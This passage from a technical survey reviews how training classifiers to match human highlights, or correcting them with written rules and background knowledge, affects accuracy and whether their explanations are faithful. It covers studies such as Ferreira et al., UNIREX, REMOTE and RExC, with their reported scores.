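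For natural language inference, the researchers trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, which has more varied sources. Combining input × gradient with the order loss worked best, raising F1 (an accuracy-like score that here weights each label equally) from 46.2 to 55.3.

They also used contrast sets, in which people edit a test example so that its meaning changes. A model passes only if it labels the original and all its edited versions correctly. Regularising attention with the mean absolute error raised the pass rate on film reviews from 73.9% to 81.3%. On natural language inference, the rate was between 12% and 19% under every combination, compared with 17% without regularisation. Finally, they used sentences built from templates to test single skills, such as handling negation. Regularising input × gradient lowered the failure rate, while the results for attention were mixed.

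Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier work explained such gains by saying that the model had learned to rely on the right words. For example, a director's name may predict the verdict in one collection of film reviews and be useless for restaurants, whereas "dull" is a complaint in both, so a model that does better on restaurants has presumably learned to use "dull". Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy, not which words the model used, and two of their results complicate this explanation.

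The gains did not depend on annotators' judgements about individual reviews. When the researchers replaced the highlights with every word from a ready-made list of sentiment words, regularising input × gradient gave 95.8% on the long film reviews, compared with 95.5% for the annotators' highlights. The unregularised model also varied greatly from run to run on those reviews, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points over only three runs, so one bad run could account for much of the gain. Ferreira and colleagues later used 15 runs and found a smaller gain on the long reviews, from an F1 of 91.0 to 93.1, largely because fewer runs went badly.

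### Checking with attribution methods outside the training

If a model has learned to rely on different words, any reasonably accurate attribution method should show the change. If only the method used in the loss shows it, the model has lowered the loss in some other way. Ferreira and colleagues applied this test to BigBird-RoBERTa, which they trained on SST-2, the version of SST with positive and negative labels, and guided with one of three attribution methods. Top-layer attention is a local method because it uses a single layer, while input × gradient and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, are global.

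They then scored the words with every method, including two that are too slow for training. ALTI traces how the attention blocks mix information from different words, and DecompX follows each word's contribution through every component of the network. These two were the most faithful methods in a check that kept or removed the top-scoring words. The researchers measured agreement with human highlights with AUC, the chance (in per cent) that a method scores a random highlighted word above a random unhighlighted one, so guessing gives 50.

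Guiding top-layer attention raised that attention's AUC from 35.6 to 78.6. Attention rollout stayed at 27.9, input × gradient went from 50.7 to 50.6, and DecompX went from 58.5 to 58.4. ALTI rose from 59.0 to 64.5, perhaps because it is built from the attention blocks, including the top one. For every method except attention itself, the word rankings from guided and ordinary models agreed about as well as those from two ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point.

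This happens because each layer replaces the numbers at a word's position with a mixture drawn from several positions. By the top layer, the position of "dull" may therefore hold mostly information about "plot". Suppose that 70% of it comes from "plot" and 30% from "dull", and that the top layer puts all its attention on that position. Top-layer attention then gives "dull" a score of 1.0, a perfect match for an annotator who highlighted only that word. Rollout, which multiplies attention through the layers, gives "plot" 0.7 and "dull" 0.3. Training can thus satisfy the loss by changing the top layer while the layers below compute as before. Ferreira and colleagues measured agreement layer by layer and found that it had risen only at the top.

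When a model is trained to match human highlights under one attribution method, agreement under that method is not evidence that its reasoning has changed. A developer who wants such evidence has to check a method that wasn't used in training.

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained a single attention head (one of several parallel attention mechanisms in a layer) of the language model BERT to match human highlights of hateful words. Its overlap score with the highlights was 0.539, compared with 0.130 for ordinary BERT. In the abstract, they call the explanations more faithful, but only one of the two faithfulness scores improved. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, while comprehensiveness worsened from 0.447 to 0.417.

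Other findings suggest that the head had learned to mark words much as annotators do, without necessarily determining the model's classification. The choice of head and upper layer to train made little difference, and classification F1 hardly changed as the researchers increased the weight of the explanation loss from 0 to 100. In one friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, the head put 99% of its attention on the slur, while the model correctly labelled the post as inoffensive. An annotator of hate speech would mark that word, but the word on its own is no reason to label the post inoffensive.

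### Forcing the whole network to comply

Guiding a global method should allow less of this, because the loss then depends on every layer. When Ferreira and colleagues first guided attention rollout with the ordinary combined loss, its AUC rose only from 27.9 to 28.7. A model trained on the explanation loss alone reached 89.4, so the network could match the highlights. The two losses conflicted, and because the researchers chose training settings by classification loss, as is usual, the explanation loss stayed at about twice its achievable minimum.

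They therefore turned the objective into a constrained problem:

minimise L_cls(θ) subject to L_expl(θ) ≤ b,

with the bound *b* close to the lowest explanation loss that a model could reach when it had nothing else to learn. In practice, the training procedure keeps adjusting the weight on the explanation loss to enforce the bound. The table gives AUC on the SST development set and F1 on two test sets.

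| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Combined loss, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
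| Constrained, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

Guiding top-layer attention more strongly improved only that attention's match with the human highlights, and DecompX's match still did not improve. Guiding rollout improved the match for every other method too, with DecompX's score rising from 58.5 to 76.9. This is good evidence that the model had come to rely more on the highlighted words. However, its F1 on SST fell from 94.4 to 91.1, and it also did worse on all four unfamiliar datasets, including Yelp, where F1 fell from 94.4 to 92.4.

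These results undermine the usual account of why explanation regularisation helps. The models that improved on unfamiliar data showed little sign of relying more on the words people highlighted, and the models that did rely more on those words got worse. Across individual runs, agreement with the highlights also did not predict F1 on unfamiliar reviews. At least part of the gain must come from some other effect of the extra loss, such as steadier training.

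The study covers one model and one task, and its conclusions about what the model relies on depend on the accuracy of DecompX and the other unguided methods. The constraint was also extreme, and Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether a weaker one would change what the model relies on without the loss of accuracy.

### The trade-off with accuracy

Human highlights omit some useful words. An annotator may mark only "utterly dull" when other words in the sentence might also help a classifier. In SST, researchers derive the highlights by applying a rule to people's ratings of separate phrases, so nobody marked the reasons for a label. A model that follows such highlights closely will therefore ignore some useful information.

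Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, studied hate speech data with several annotators per post. Regularising attention towards every word that any annotator had marked mostly worked better than using only the words that all of them had marked, which suggests that the disputed words also carried information.

The wider comparison covers four language models and 14 versions of classification tasks. Regularisation raised average F1 in six of the 14 for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. With only three runs per setting, 83% of BERT's gains held up in a check for chance variation, but none of GPT-Neo's did. The clearest success was with BERT, when it was trained to recognise arguments on one set of topics and tested on others. Regularisation raised its F1 by 14% on the new topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. The other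 three models showed no comparable gain.

All four models have between 110 and 160 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Kamp and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues that regularised attention in Llama-2-7b, which has 7 billion parameters, but its losses targeted faithfulness criteria such as sufficiency. The evidence on matching human highlights therefore comes mainly from small classifiers. However, the mechanism that Ferreira and colleagues describe does not depend on a network being small, and a deeper network has more layers below the top where the computation can stay the same.

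Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, take the attribution method out of the loss altogether, so that training cannot teach the model to manipulate it. They show the model the highlighted words as a text in its own right, here "utterly dull". An added loss rewards a higher output for the correct label on this text than on random selections of words from the same review. The full objective is

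w₁ × classification loss + w₂ × highlight loss, with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

An algorithm then tries about 30 settings of the weights to map the best available compromises between accuracy and agreement.

For hate speech detection with DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the selected compromise improved agreement with the highlights by 1.1 points and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. With a simple model based on word frequencies, agreement improved by 7.0 points but accuracy fell by 9.4. On film reviews and tweets, any loss of accuracy was smaller, and accuracy often rose slightly, but agreement improved by no more than 1.3 points.

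Resck and colleagues present this as an answer to Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection to pursuing plausibility, because their training changes the model's decisions and never the explainer. That is true, but in the language models they train only the final layer, and they acknowledge that removing a network's shortcuts would mean updating most of its weights. For DistilBERT on hate speech, sufficiency improved by 0.25 while comprehensiveness fell by 0.03. The gain in sufficiency need not reflect how the model classifies whole posts, because a model trained on highlights in isolation will be more confident when it is tested the same way.

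### Making faithfulness a separate goal

Explanation regularisation assumes that the attribution method is faithful and will remain so during training. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, drop this assumption and give faithfulness a loss of its own:

L = L_task + α_c L_comp + α_s L_suff + α_p L_plaus.

In the main design, one network classifies the text and another, the extractor, highlights words. The plausibility loss L_plaus trains the extractor to reproduce human highlights. The other two losses train the classifier to behave as if the extractor's words mattered. It learns to lose confidence when those words are removed (L_comp) and to stay confident when only those words remain (L_suff).

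Chan and colleagues could switch the losses on and off separately. They also tried fixed highlights in place of a trained extractor. These are their results on SST, where high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as faithful:

| Training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a gradient-based attribution method | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| Plausibility only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9% |
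| Plausibility and faithfulness | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
| Faithfulness only, human highlights | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
| Faithfulness only, the words people did not highlight | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |

Training for plausibility alone left both faithfulness scores close to those of the ordinary model. This is unsurprising, since the extractor was a separate network that learned to imitate annotators and did not influence the classifier. Adding the faithfulness losses more than doubled comprehensiveness and lowered accuracy by about one point.

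The last row shows why such scores are hard to interpret once a model has been trained to improve them. The researchers inverted the human highlights, so that the explanation in our example would be "The plot is", and trained the classifier to be faithful to the inverted highlights. Comprehensiveness rose about as much as it did with the real highlights, though sufficiency got worse. Accuracy barely changed, so the classifier was unlikely to be judging reviews mainly by the words people had not highlighted. It may instead have learned how to respond when those words were missing, which is the weakness that Hsia and colleagues exposed with their wrapper. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes similar training in its definition of faithfulness, under which a score based on masking is valid only if the model saw masked texts in training. The doubts that Hsia and colleagues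 raised about training on masked copies apply here too.

Chan and colleagues also asked people to guess a model's label from its highlights. For one competing system, a select-predict model that had also trained on human highlights, people guessed correctly only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The system often predicted the wrong label while its highlights still resembled the ones people had given for the right label, so it scored well on agreement with annotators but misled readers about its predictions.

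### When agreement goes with correct answers

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) studied how agreement relates to accuracy in answering questions about images, where the highlights are regions of the picture. Earlier work had found that regularisation improved accuracy on such questions even with random highlights, so the gains could not have come from what people marked. *VISFIS* therefore combined the usual agreement loss with three others, which train the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant ones, and to give unimportant regions attribution scores near zero.

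They tested the method on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, and included questions whose typical answers differed from those in training. Accuracy on those questions rose from 36.8% to 43.8%, but with random highlights it fell to 33.3%, so the content of the highlights clearly mattered here.

Ying and colleagues then sorted about 4 million individual predictions by how faithful their explanations were, as measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Among those with the most faithful explanations, predictions were correct about 12.5% of the time when the explanation agreed least with the human highlights and about 90% of the time when it agreed most. Among those with the least faithful explanations, agreement had essentially no relation to correctness. This would be expected if agreement is informative only when the attribution scores reflect what the model used. However, the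 correlation does not establish that training for agreement made the answers correct.

The full method had the highest accuracy, but its explanations were not the most human-like. Its agreement score was 22.7, compared with 28.8 for a model without any highlights and 37.2 for a model trained with the agreement loss alone, which got 41.6% of the harder questions right. A developer who chose the model that agreed most with people would have picked a less accurate one.

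Accuracy rose in these experiments but fell when Ferreira and colleagues forced a text classifier to rely on highlighted words. The quality of the highlights may explain part of the difference. The CLEVR-XAI highlights come from the program that generated the scenes and mark the relevant objects exactly, so a model loses little by ignoring everything else. The same method raised accuracy on the harder questions by only 2.5 points on real photographs, where the highlights were the parts of a blurred image that people had revealed with a mouse to answer a question.

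## Turning written advice into rules that correct a model

A human highlight marks the words that justify one label, but it doesn't describe the model's mistake or show where else the model might make it. An annotator who writes sentences can describe the mistake in general terms, and software can then look for it in unannotated texts. Yao and colleagues built a system that does this, REMOTE, to adapt a classifier trained on one kind of text, such as music reviews, to another, such as film reviews. It needs the trained classifier and unlabelled texts of the new kind, but not the original training data.

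### From a heat map to a rule

Annotators read a sentence and label it, then look at a heat map in which the colour of each word shows its attribution score. If the colours don't fit their reading, they describe the faulty pattern by stating which words occur, what kind of words they are (a verb, a person's name, a positive word) and how they are related (two words apart, subject and verb). Finally, they advise which scores should rise or fall. In one example, a classifier has missed a hateful post about Sweden, and the annotator advises making "Sweden" neutral and letting "failure" count more towards hate.

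A parser turns each explanation into a logical rule of the form B → H, where B is the pattern and H is the label and advice. In the earlier example, "They prove more distressing than attractive", B combines the assertions about the three words, their sentiment and their order. H contains the label "negative" and the advice to raise the score of "distressing".

The parser uses a combinatory categorial grammar. Each entry in its lexicon specifies what a phrase can combine with and what it contributes to the logical meaning, so the parser can build the meaning of a sentence from its parts. The lexicon maps 301 common expressions to 83 predicates, which call 25 functions. For example, "political", "religious" and "nationality" all lead to a function that checks whether a word names a national, religious or political group.

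The software runs each rule on the sentence that prompted it and discards any rule that doesn't match. About 85% of explanations parsed correctly at first, and the researchers fixed the rest by adding missing words such as "religion" to the lexicon. On 116 further explanations, the parser was right 92.2% of the time without changes.

### Matching other sentences

Under strict matching, the example rule would apply only to sentences that contain "distressing" and "attractive". Soft matching also accepts words with similar meanings, which REMOTE finds by comparing the vectors that BERT computes for words in context. The rule then matches "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining", which receives the label "negative" and the advice to raise the score of "depressing".

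Soft matching also relaxes distances. If *d* is the number of words between two words and *d*ᵣ is the largest number the annotator allowed, the score is

z = 1 if d ≤ dᵣ, and otherwise z = max(1 − ¼ · ((d − dᵣ) / (|dᵣ| + 1))², 0).

Suppose the annotator allowed one word in between and a sentence has three. Then z = 1 − ¼ · (2/2)² = 0.75. A soft version of "and" combines this with the scores for other conditions:

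AND(z₁, z₂) = max(z₁ + z₂ − 1, 0).

If the words themselves match with a score of 0.80, the combined score is AND(0.75, 0.80) = 0.55. The researchers set the threshold for film reviews at 0.60, so REMOTE would reject this sentence. Small shortfalls add up quickly under this formula, so five conditions that each score 0.90 give only 0.50.

For film reviews, 29 explanations strictly matched 1,308 sentences, and 94.2% of the resulting labels were right. Soft matching raised the number of matches to 1,737 and lowered precision to 91.7%. For one of the hate speech tasks, it raised the number of matches from 329 to 370 and lowered precision from 75.1% to 69.2%. If the 370 include the original 329, only about 9 of the 41 additional posts received the right label. Yao and colleagues therefore mostly took labels from strict matches and used soft matches only for advice about scores.

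The matching method comes from *Learning from Explanations with Neural Execution Tree* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2019), earlier work by the same research group that used explanations only to label data. The group collected explanations such as "the word price is directly preceded by fair". Strict matching would miss "Decent sushi at a fair enough price", so they introduced soft scores.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Teaching Machine Comprehension with Compositional Explanations*, applied the idea to SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage. With 26 explanations, collected in 65 minutes, their model reached an F1 of 70.14%. Spending the same time collecting plain answers gave 16.37%. However, training on the strictly matched questions alone gave 38.35%, and adding soft matches raised this to 41.95%. The rest of the gain came when the researchers also trained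 on unmatched questions and trained the matching modules together with the model. The parser also limited the method, as it could handle only 163 of the 570 explanations that had passed quality control.

Labels specify which answers are right but not how a model should reach them. With REMOTE, the group also tried to influence how the model reaches its answers.

### Correcting scores and interactions

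REMOTE's training objective is the loss given earlier, L = L′ + α(L_attr + L_inter). Here L′ is the classification loss on the labels that the rules assign, and the other two terms are

L_attr = Σ (φᶜ(p; x) − tᶜₚ)², summed over classes *c* and phrases *p*,

L_inter = Σ (ψᶜ(p, q; x) − τᶜₚ,q)², summed over classes *c* and pairs of phrases *p*, *q*.

φ is the attribution score of a phrase and ψ is the interaction score of a pair. The targets *t* and τ are 1 if the advice is to raise a score and 0 if it is to lower it. An interaction is the change in one phrase's score when the other is masked:

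ψᶜ(p, q; x) = φᶜ(p; x) − φᶜ(p; x without q).

Suppose "depressing" has a score of 0.30 for the negative class. Advice to raise that score produces a penalty of (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. If the score drops to 0.10 when "than" is masked, the interaction between the two words is 0.20, and advice to raise the interaction would add a penalty of (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. With α = 0.01, the two penalties add about 0.011 to the loss.

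Yao and colleagues trained models with two attribution methods. Sampling and occlusion (SOC) replaces the words around a phrase with sampled alternatives, removes the phrase and averages the change in the output. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual sentence. The correction is quite narrow under either method, because only phrases mentioned in the advice have targets. In the hate speech task with 370 soft matches, 291 of the matched posts had a target for just one phrase or pair.

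### Effects on accuracy and bias

The researchers trained hate speech classifiers on HatEval, a collection of tweets, or on posts from the white supremacist website Stormfront, and adapted them to posts from the social network Gab. They also adapted a sentiment classifier from Amazon music reviews to the film reviews in SST-2. Collecting explanations took 80 minutes for HatEval, 94 for Stormfront and 15 for Amazon. For comparison, they trained the same classifiers on as many ordinary labels as annotators could provide in that time.

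They measured bias in the hate speech classifiers on 77,000 sentences built from templates. The false positive rate difference is

FPRD = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|, summed over identity terms *t* such as "women",

where FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the model flags as toxic, and FPRₜ is the same share among sentences containing *t*. Lower values mean that the model treats the groups more equally. These are the results for BERT-Large, where "target" is the new kind of text and "source" the original kind:

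| Training | HatEval to Gab: target F1 | Source F1 | FPRD | Stormfront to Gab: target F1 | Source F1 | FPRD | Amazon to SST-2: target F1 | Source F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 31.4 | 63.7 | 124.3 | 41.9 | 59.5 | 17.1 | 87.7 | 92.9 |
| Ordinary labels, same annotation time | 40.7 | 60.8 | 175.1 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 24.3 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Advice only | 37.5 | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.7 | 56.4 | 0.5 | 89.4 | 92.7 |
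| Advice and labels from rules | 46.1 | 62.0 | 15.3 | 52.2 | 49.0 | 10.0 | 90.3 | 92.7 |
| All target labels | 52.5 | 51.3 | 98.0 | 53.8 | 46.0 | 142.3 | 94.4 | 92.5 |

Advice and rule-generated labels together gave a higher target F1 than ordinary labels on all three tasks. On Stormfront, their target F1 was within two points of the score from training on every target label, but source F1 fell by more than ten points.

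Most of the gain in F1 came from the labels. With the smaller BERT-Base, training on the rule-generated labels alone raised target F1 from 29.5 to 45.1 for HatEval, from 42.1 to 49.0 for Stormfront and from 83.5 to 86.0 for Amazon. The advice about scores added another 1.5, 2.1 and 1.3 points, respectively.

The results for bias are less stable. With RoBERTa, advice and labels together raised FPRD from 61.6 to 97.8 for HatEval and from 43.8 to 77.5 for Stormfront. When the labels came from soft matches instead, FPRD was 8.6 for HatEval and 19.2 for Stormfront. FPRD shifted so much after a small change in the labels that any single value is hard to trust.

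In tests on BERT-Base with advice only, soft matching improved target F1 over strict matching by 1.1 points for HatEval, 1.9 for Stormfront and 0.1 for Amazon. With three runs per setting and a standard deviation of 4.4 points for HatEval, these differences are weak evidence. The interaction term had mixed effects:

| Scores corrected | HatEval to Gab: target F1 | FPRD | Stormfront to Gab: target F1 | FPRD |
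|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 115.6 | 42.1 | 16.0 |
| Attribution | 36.8 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 7.2 |
| Interaction | 31.8 | 170.7 | 43.2 | 8.5 |
| Both | 39.9 | 56.2 | 45.7 | 12.6 |

Correcting both kinds of score gave the highest F1, but correcting attribution alone gave the lowest FPRD on both tasks. Yao and colleagues conclude that both corrections help reduce bias, but these figures support that only for attribution.

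### Whether the models' reasoning changed

The advice-only runs are the most informative about faithfulness, because they include no rule-generated labels. Across four networks, advice alone raised target F1 in all 12 comparisons and lowered FPRD in all eight hate speech comparisons. This is good behavioural evidence that the training changed how the models decide, but it doesn't establish that they now rely on the words the annotators named.

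In the hate speech tasks, the researchers used only explanations of posts that annotators had labelled hateful. Training on them may have made the models more likely to flag any post, which would raise F1 for a model that had been missing many hateful posts. Explanations of harmless posts helped less. For HatEval, they raised target F1 only to 32.1 and increased FPRD from 115.6 to 175.3, although one might expect them to prevent false alarms best. A low FPRD is also ambiguous, because a model that flagged nothing would score zero.

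Ferreira and colleagues tested their models with attribution methods they had not used in training, but Yao and colleagues report no such check. Their only evidence about attributions is a pair of heat maps for one sentence, before and after correction, and they made both with SOC, which the training had optimised. They could have scored the SOC-trained models with integrated gradients, the other method they had available. Unlike attention weights, SOC scores measure changes in the model's output, but a model could still satisfy the loss by responding differently to altered sentences.

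The procedure also depends on the first heat map being faithful. If SOC misrepresents the original model, annotators will correct faults the model doesn't have and miss faults it does have.

### Language models in place of the parser

A hand-built lexicon limits what annotators can write, so later researchers replaced the parser with neural networks. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let developers write corrections such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". One part of the network, the gate, estimates the probability *g* that the condition *c* holds for an input *x*. Another part, *I*, predicts the label from the input and the consequence *q*. The system mixes this prediction with that of the original model *f*:

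output = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x).

If the gate gives 0.90, the corrected prediction is 95% positive and the original prediction is 30% positive, the output is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30, or about 89% positive. The advice stays outside the weights, so developers can remove it to see what difference it makes. To keep the network from ignoring the advice, the researchers trained it on sentences with invented words such as "wug". The meanings of these words changed from example to example and appeared only in the correction.

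They tested the system on restaurant reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse. Corrections specifying which of the two should decide the label raised agreement with the intended label from 52.1% to 79.6%. Where the condition did not hold, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same. This is stronger evidence than REMOTE provides that the advice affected the answer, but it doesn't explain why the gate treated a condition as met.

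More recent systems have a language model write the rule as code. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use neither an annotator nor a parser. They show GPT-4o examples from a dataset and ask for superficial patterns that might predict the label, each with a line of code that detects it. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code, and they use statistical tests to keep only the patterns associated with a label. One such pattern in natural language inference is a negative word in the hypothesis, which is associated with contradiction.

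They then test whether a classifier relies on each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. For example, it replaces "no one knows this construction style" with "this construction style is unknown". If the classifier becomes less confident in "contradiction", it was relying on the negative word. The rewrites are ordinary sentences, so this test avoids the unnatural inputs that masking produces. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 rewrites kept the correct label.

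BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The pattern most strongly associated with a label has "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Neither model showed significant reliance on it, though only 27 rewritten pairs were available for that test. A strong correlation between a pattern and a label is therefore not enough to conclude that a model uses the pattern.

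Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the kind of independent test that is missing for REMOTE. They corrected BERT by retraining it on data in which the patterns no longer predicted the label, and they left the rewritten sentences out of that data. Retraining only the final layer reduced the average effect of removing a pattern by 62%. But accuracy fell by 3.4 points on ordinary test sentences, and from 62% to 38% on the group of sentences the model handled worst.

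Another method trained BERT alongside a simple model that was given only the patterns, so that BERT's training rewarded learning them less. It reduced the effect by 52% on average, though the reduction varied widely between runs. Yet accuracy rose from 52.4% to 63.8% on HANS, a test set designed to detect models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Changes in accuracy therefore don't always match changes in reliance on the patterns, which is another reason not to infer from REMOTE's better transfer that the model's reasoning changed.

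Removing the annotator has a drawback, because someone still has to decide which patterns a model should not use. For toxic comments, the system listed derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" as spurious patterns. These words had the largest effect on the classifiers' predictions, but most people would consider an insult a good reason to call a comment toxic.

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) keeps a person involved but uses rules instead of a neural classifier. A language model writes the rules, which are search patterns that find personal information in court decisions, and people can comment on any rule in plain words. One rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as "1432/03". After someone pointed this out in one sentence, the language model revised the rules, and F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. The revision, which also covered comments on two other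 rules, took 92 seconds. F1 fell by 2.7 points for one category that nobody had commented on.

The finished rules produce the answers without the language model, so naming the rule that matched is a faithful explanation by construction. However, the rules are less accurate. On 127 full court decisions, 22 such rules found 72% of the personal information with 74% precision, while a neural model trained on the same task found 92% with 84% precision.

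## Passing the answer through background knowledge

RuleChef's rules are faithful explanations, but they miss cases that a neural network catches. Developers who want to keep the network can give it written facts to use in reaching its answer. An explanation that cites those facts is faithful if the network relied on them.

*Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system of this kind called RExC, which explains each answer with both a highlight and a sentence. Its background knowledge comes from COMET, a language model that learned from human-written facts about everyday life and can generate new ones about a given phrase.

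### Five steps from input to answer

One of the paper's examples pairs the premise "Two men are competing in a bicycle race" with the hypothesis "People are riding bikes". RExC handles it in five steps:

1. A selector reads both sentences and picks out "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes".
2. COMET receives each of these phrases and generates short facts about it, including "bicycle race requires bikes", "bicycle race needs helmet" and "men are people".
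3. Another selector keeps the facts that help with this pair. It keeps the ones about bikes and people and drops the one about helmets.
4. A text generator receives the remaining facts along with the sentence pair and writes "Competing in a bicycle race requires men riding bikes".
5. A predictor receives the explanation and the sentence pair and outputs "entailment".

The explanation comes before the answer and can influence it, but the predictor also receives the original sentences. It could infer the entailment directly from "bicycle race" and "riding bikes" without using the explanation.

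The steps in RExC also exchange vectors rather than words. RExC puts the selected facts into words only for the reader, and the predictor uses the generator's final internal state, not the finished sentence. These vectors may contain information missing from the text, so even a predictor that relied entirely on them might not use what the reader sees.

### How the selectors learn without labels

RExC's training data contain correct answers and human-written explanations, but no labels showing which words or facts to select. The selectors learn which choices help the rest of the network reproduce those answers and explanations.

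Each word has a switch *z* that lets it through at 1 and blocks it at 0. A switch with only these two values would be hard to train, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves the switch unchanged and so doesn't show how to adjust the weights. RExC therefore draws each switch from the HardKuma distribution, which often produces exactly 0 or 1 but can also produce values in between. The training procedure can then calculate whether opening a switch slightly further would have lowered the loss, and make helpful settings more likely.

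Without a further constraint, the selector could simply let every word through. The loss for word selection therefore includes two penalties:

L₁ = −E + λ₀ Σ zᵢ + λ₁ Σ |zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁|.

E is high when the network assigns a high probability to both the correct answer and the human explanation. The next term penalizes each selected word, and the last one penalizes each pair of neighbouring words in which only one is selected, which favours whole phrases over scattered words.

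Majumder and colleagues set both λ₀ and λ₁ to 1. Selecting "men" and "bicycle race" from the premise gives a penalty of 6, with 3 for the words and 3 for the changes. Adding "competing", which is not next to the other selected words, would raise the penalty to 4 + 5 = 9, so the word is worth including only if it improves E by more than 3. The selector for facts is trained in the same way, but without the penalty for changes between neighbours.

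Human explanations still guide the selection indirectly. The e-SNLI annotators had to write their explanations using words they had highlighted, so training a network to reproduce their sentences encourages it to select the same words. In an earlier version of the paper, RExC's selections matched the human highlights in e-SNLI with an F1 of 73.5, compared with 69.8 without the background knowledge.

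### Better explanations for mostly the same answers

Annotators judged whether each explanation justified the answer. "Yes" counted as 1, "weak yes" as ⅔, "weak no" as ⅓ and "no" as 0, and the table gives the averages out of 100. The ratings cover only explanations of correct answers. In ComVE, the model has to identify which of two sentences defies common sense.

| Version | ComVE: rating | Accuracy | e-SNLI: rating | Accuracy | CoS-E: rating | Accuracy |
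|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written explanations | 91.6 | – | 98.1 | – | 84.8 | – |
| Full RExC | 87.3 | 97.2 | 94.9 | 92.9 | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| No selection of facts | 84.4 | 97.1 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| No selection of words | 67.2 | 96.5 | 83.4 | 92.3 | 66.7 | 81.4 |
| No knowledge or selection of words | 66.6 | 96.0 | 82.9 | 92.2 | 65.9 | 80.8 |
| Facts retrieved from ConceptNet | 62.2 | 96.4 | 87.6 | 92.7 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
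| Selected facts as the explanation | 65.8 | 96.7 | 88.3 | 92.4 | 83.4 | 83.1 |

Adding knowledge and word selection together raised the ComVE rating from 66.6 to 87.3, and on CoS-E annotators rated RExC's explanations above the human-written ones. Adding knowledge without word selection helped very little, presumably because COMET's facts are useful only when they concern the right words. For example, one ComVE question is whether it makes less sense to dye hair with detergent or with bleach. An earlier system's explanation was "Detergent is only used on clothes." RExC selected the fact that detergent is a cleaning agent and explained that detergent can clean but cannot dye hair or clothes.

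Retrieved facts worked less well than generated ones. ConceptNet, a large knowledge graph of everyday facts, returned nothing for any of the selected phrases in 23% of e-SNLI examples. On ComVE, explanations with retrieved facts scored lower than those without any added knowledge. COMET can generate a fact about any phrase, but some of its facts may be false, and readers can't trace them to a source as they can with facts from ConceptNet.

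Accuracy changed far less than the ratings. On ComVE, the model without knowledge or word selection was right 96.0% of the time and full RExC 97.2%, so they must have both answered the same 93% or more of the questions correctly. Most of the improvement in explanations therefore concerns answers that the model would have got right anyway. Full RExC may have reached those answers in a different way, but neither accuracy nor ratings can show whether it did.

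The knowledge changed some answers. In the earlier version of the paper, removing it while keeping word selection lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.0% on CoS-E and from 79.8% to 77.1% on a set of commonsense questions about images. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

The version in the last row of the table trained only on correct answers and presented the selected facts as its explanation, so it could not have learned to imitate annotators' sentences. Its facts still received a rating of 83.4 on CoS-E, well above the 65.9 for explanations from the model that had imitated human sentences without knowledge or word selection. People can evidently find an explanation convincing even when its content was selected only to help predict the answer.

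### Whether the answer depends on the facts

Majumder and colleagues tested the selected facts with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the accuracy of retrained models instead of the probabilities one model assigns. On e-SNLI, comprehensiveness was 0.49 for the selected facts and 0.14 for random facts. Sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.09 for the selected facts and 0.51 for random facts.

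These differences are large, but the comprehensiveness score is hard to reconcile with the ablation. A loss of 0.49 would take accuracy on e-SNLI from 92.9% to about 44%, yet the version with no knowledge or word selection reached 92.2%, so the selected facts can't be necessary for labelling the sentence pairs. Retraining also raises the problem Hsia and colleagues identified, because the retrained model is not the one whose answers needed explaining.

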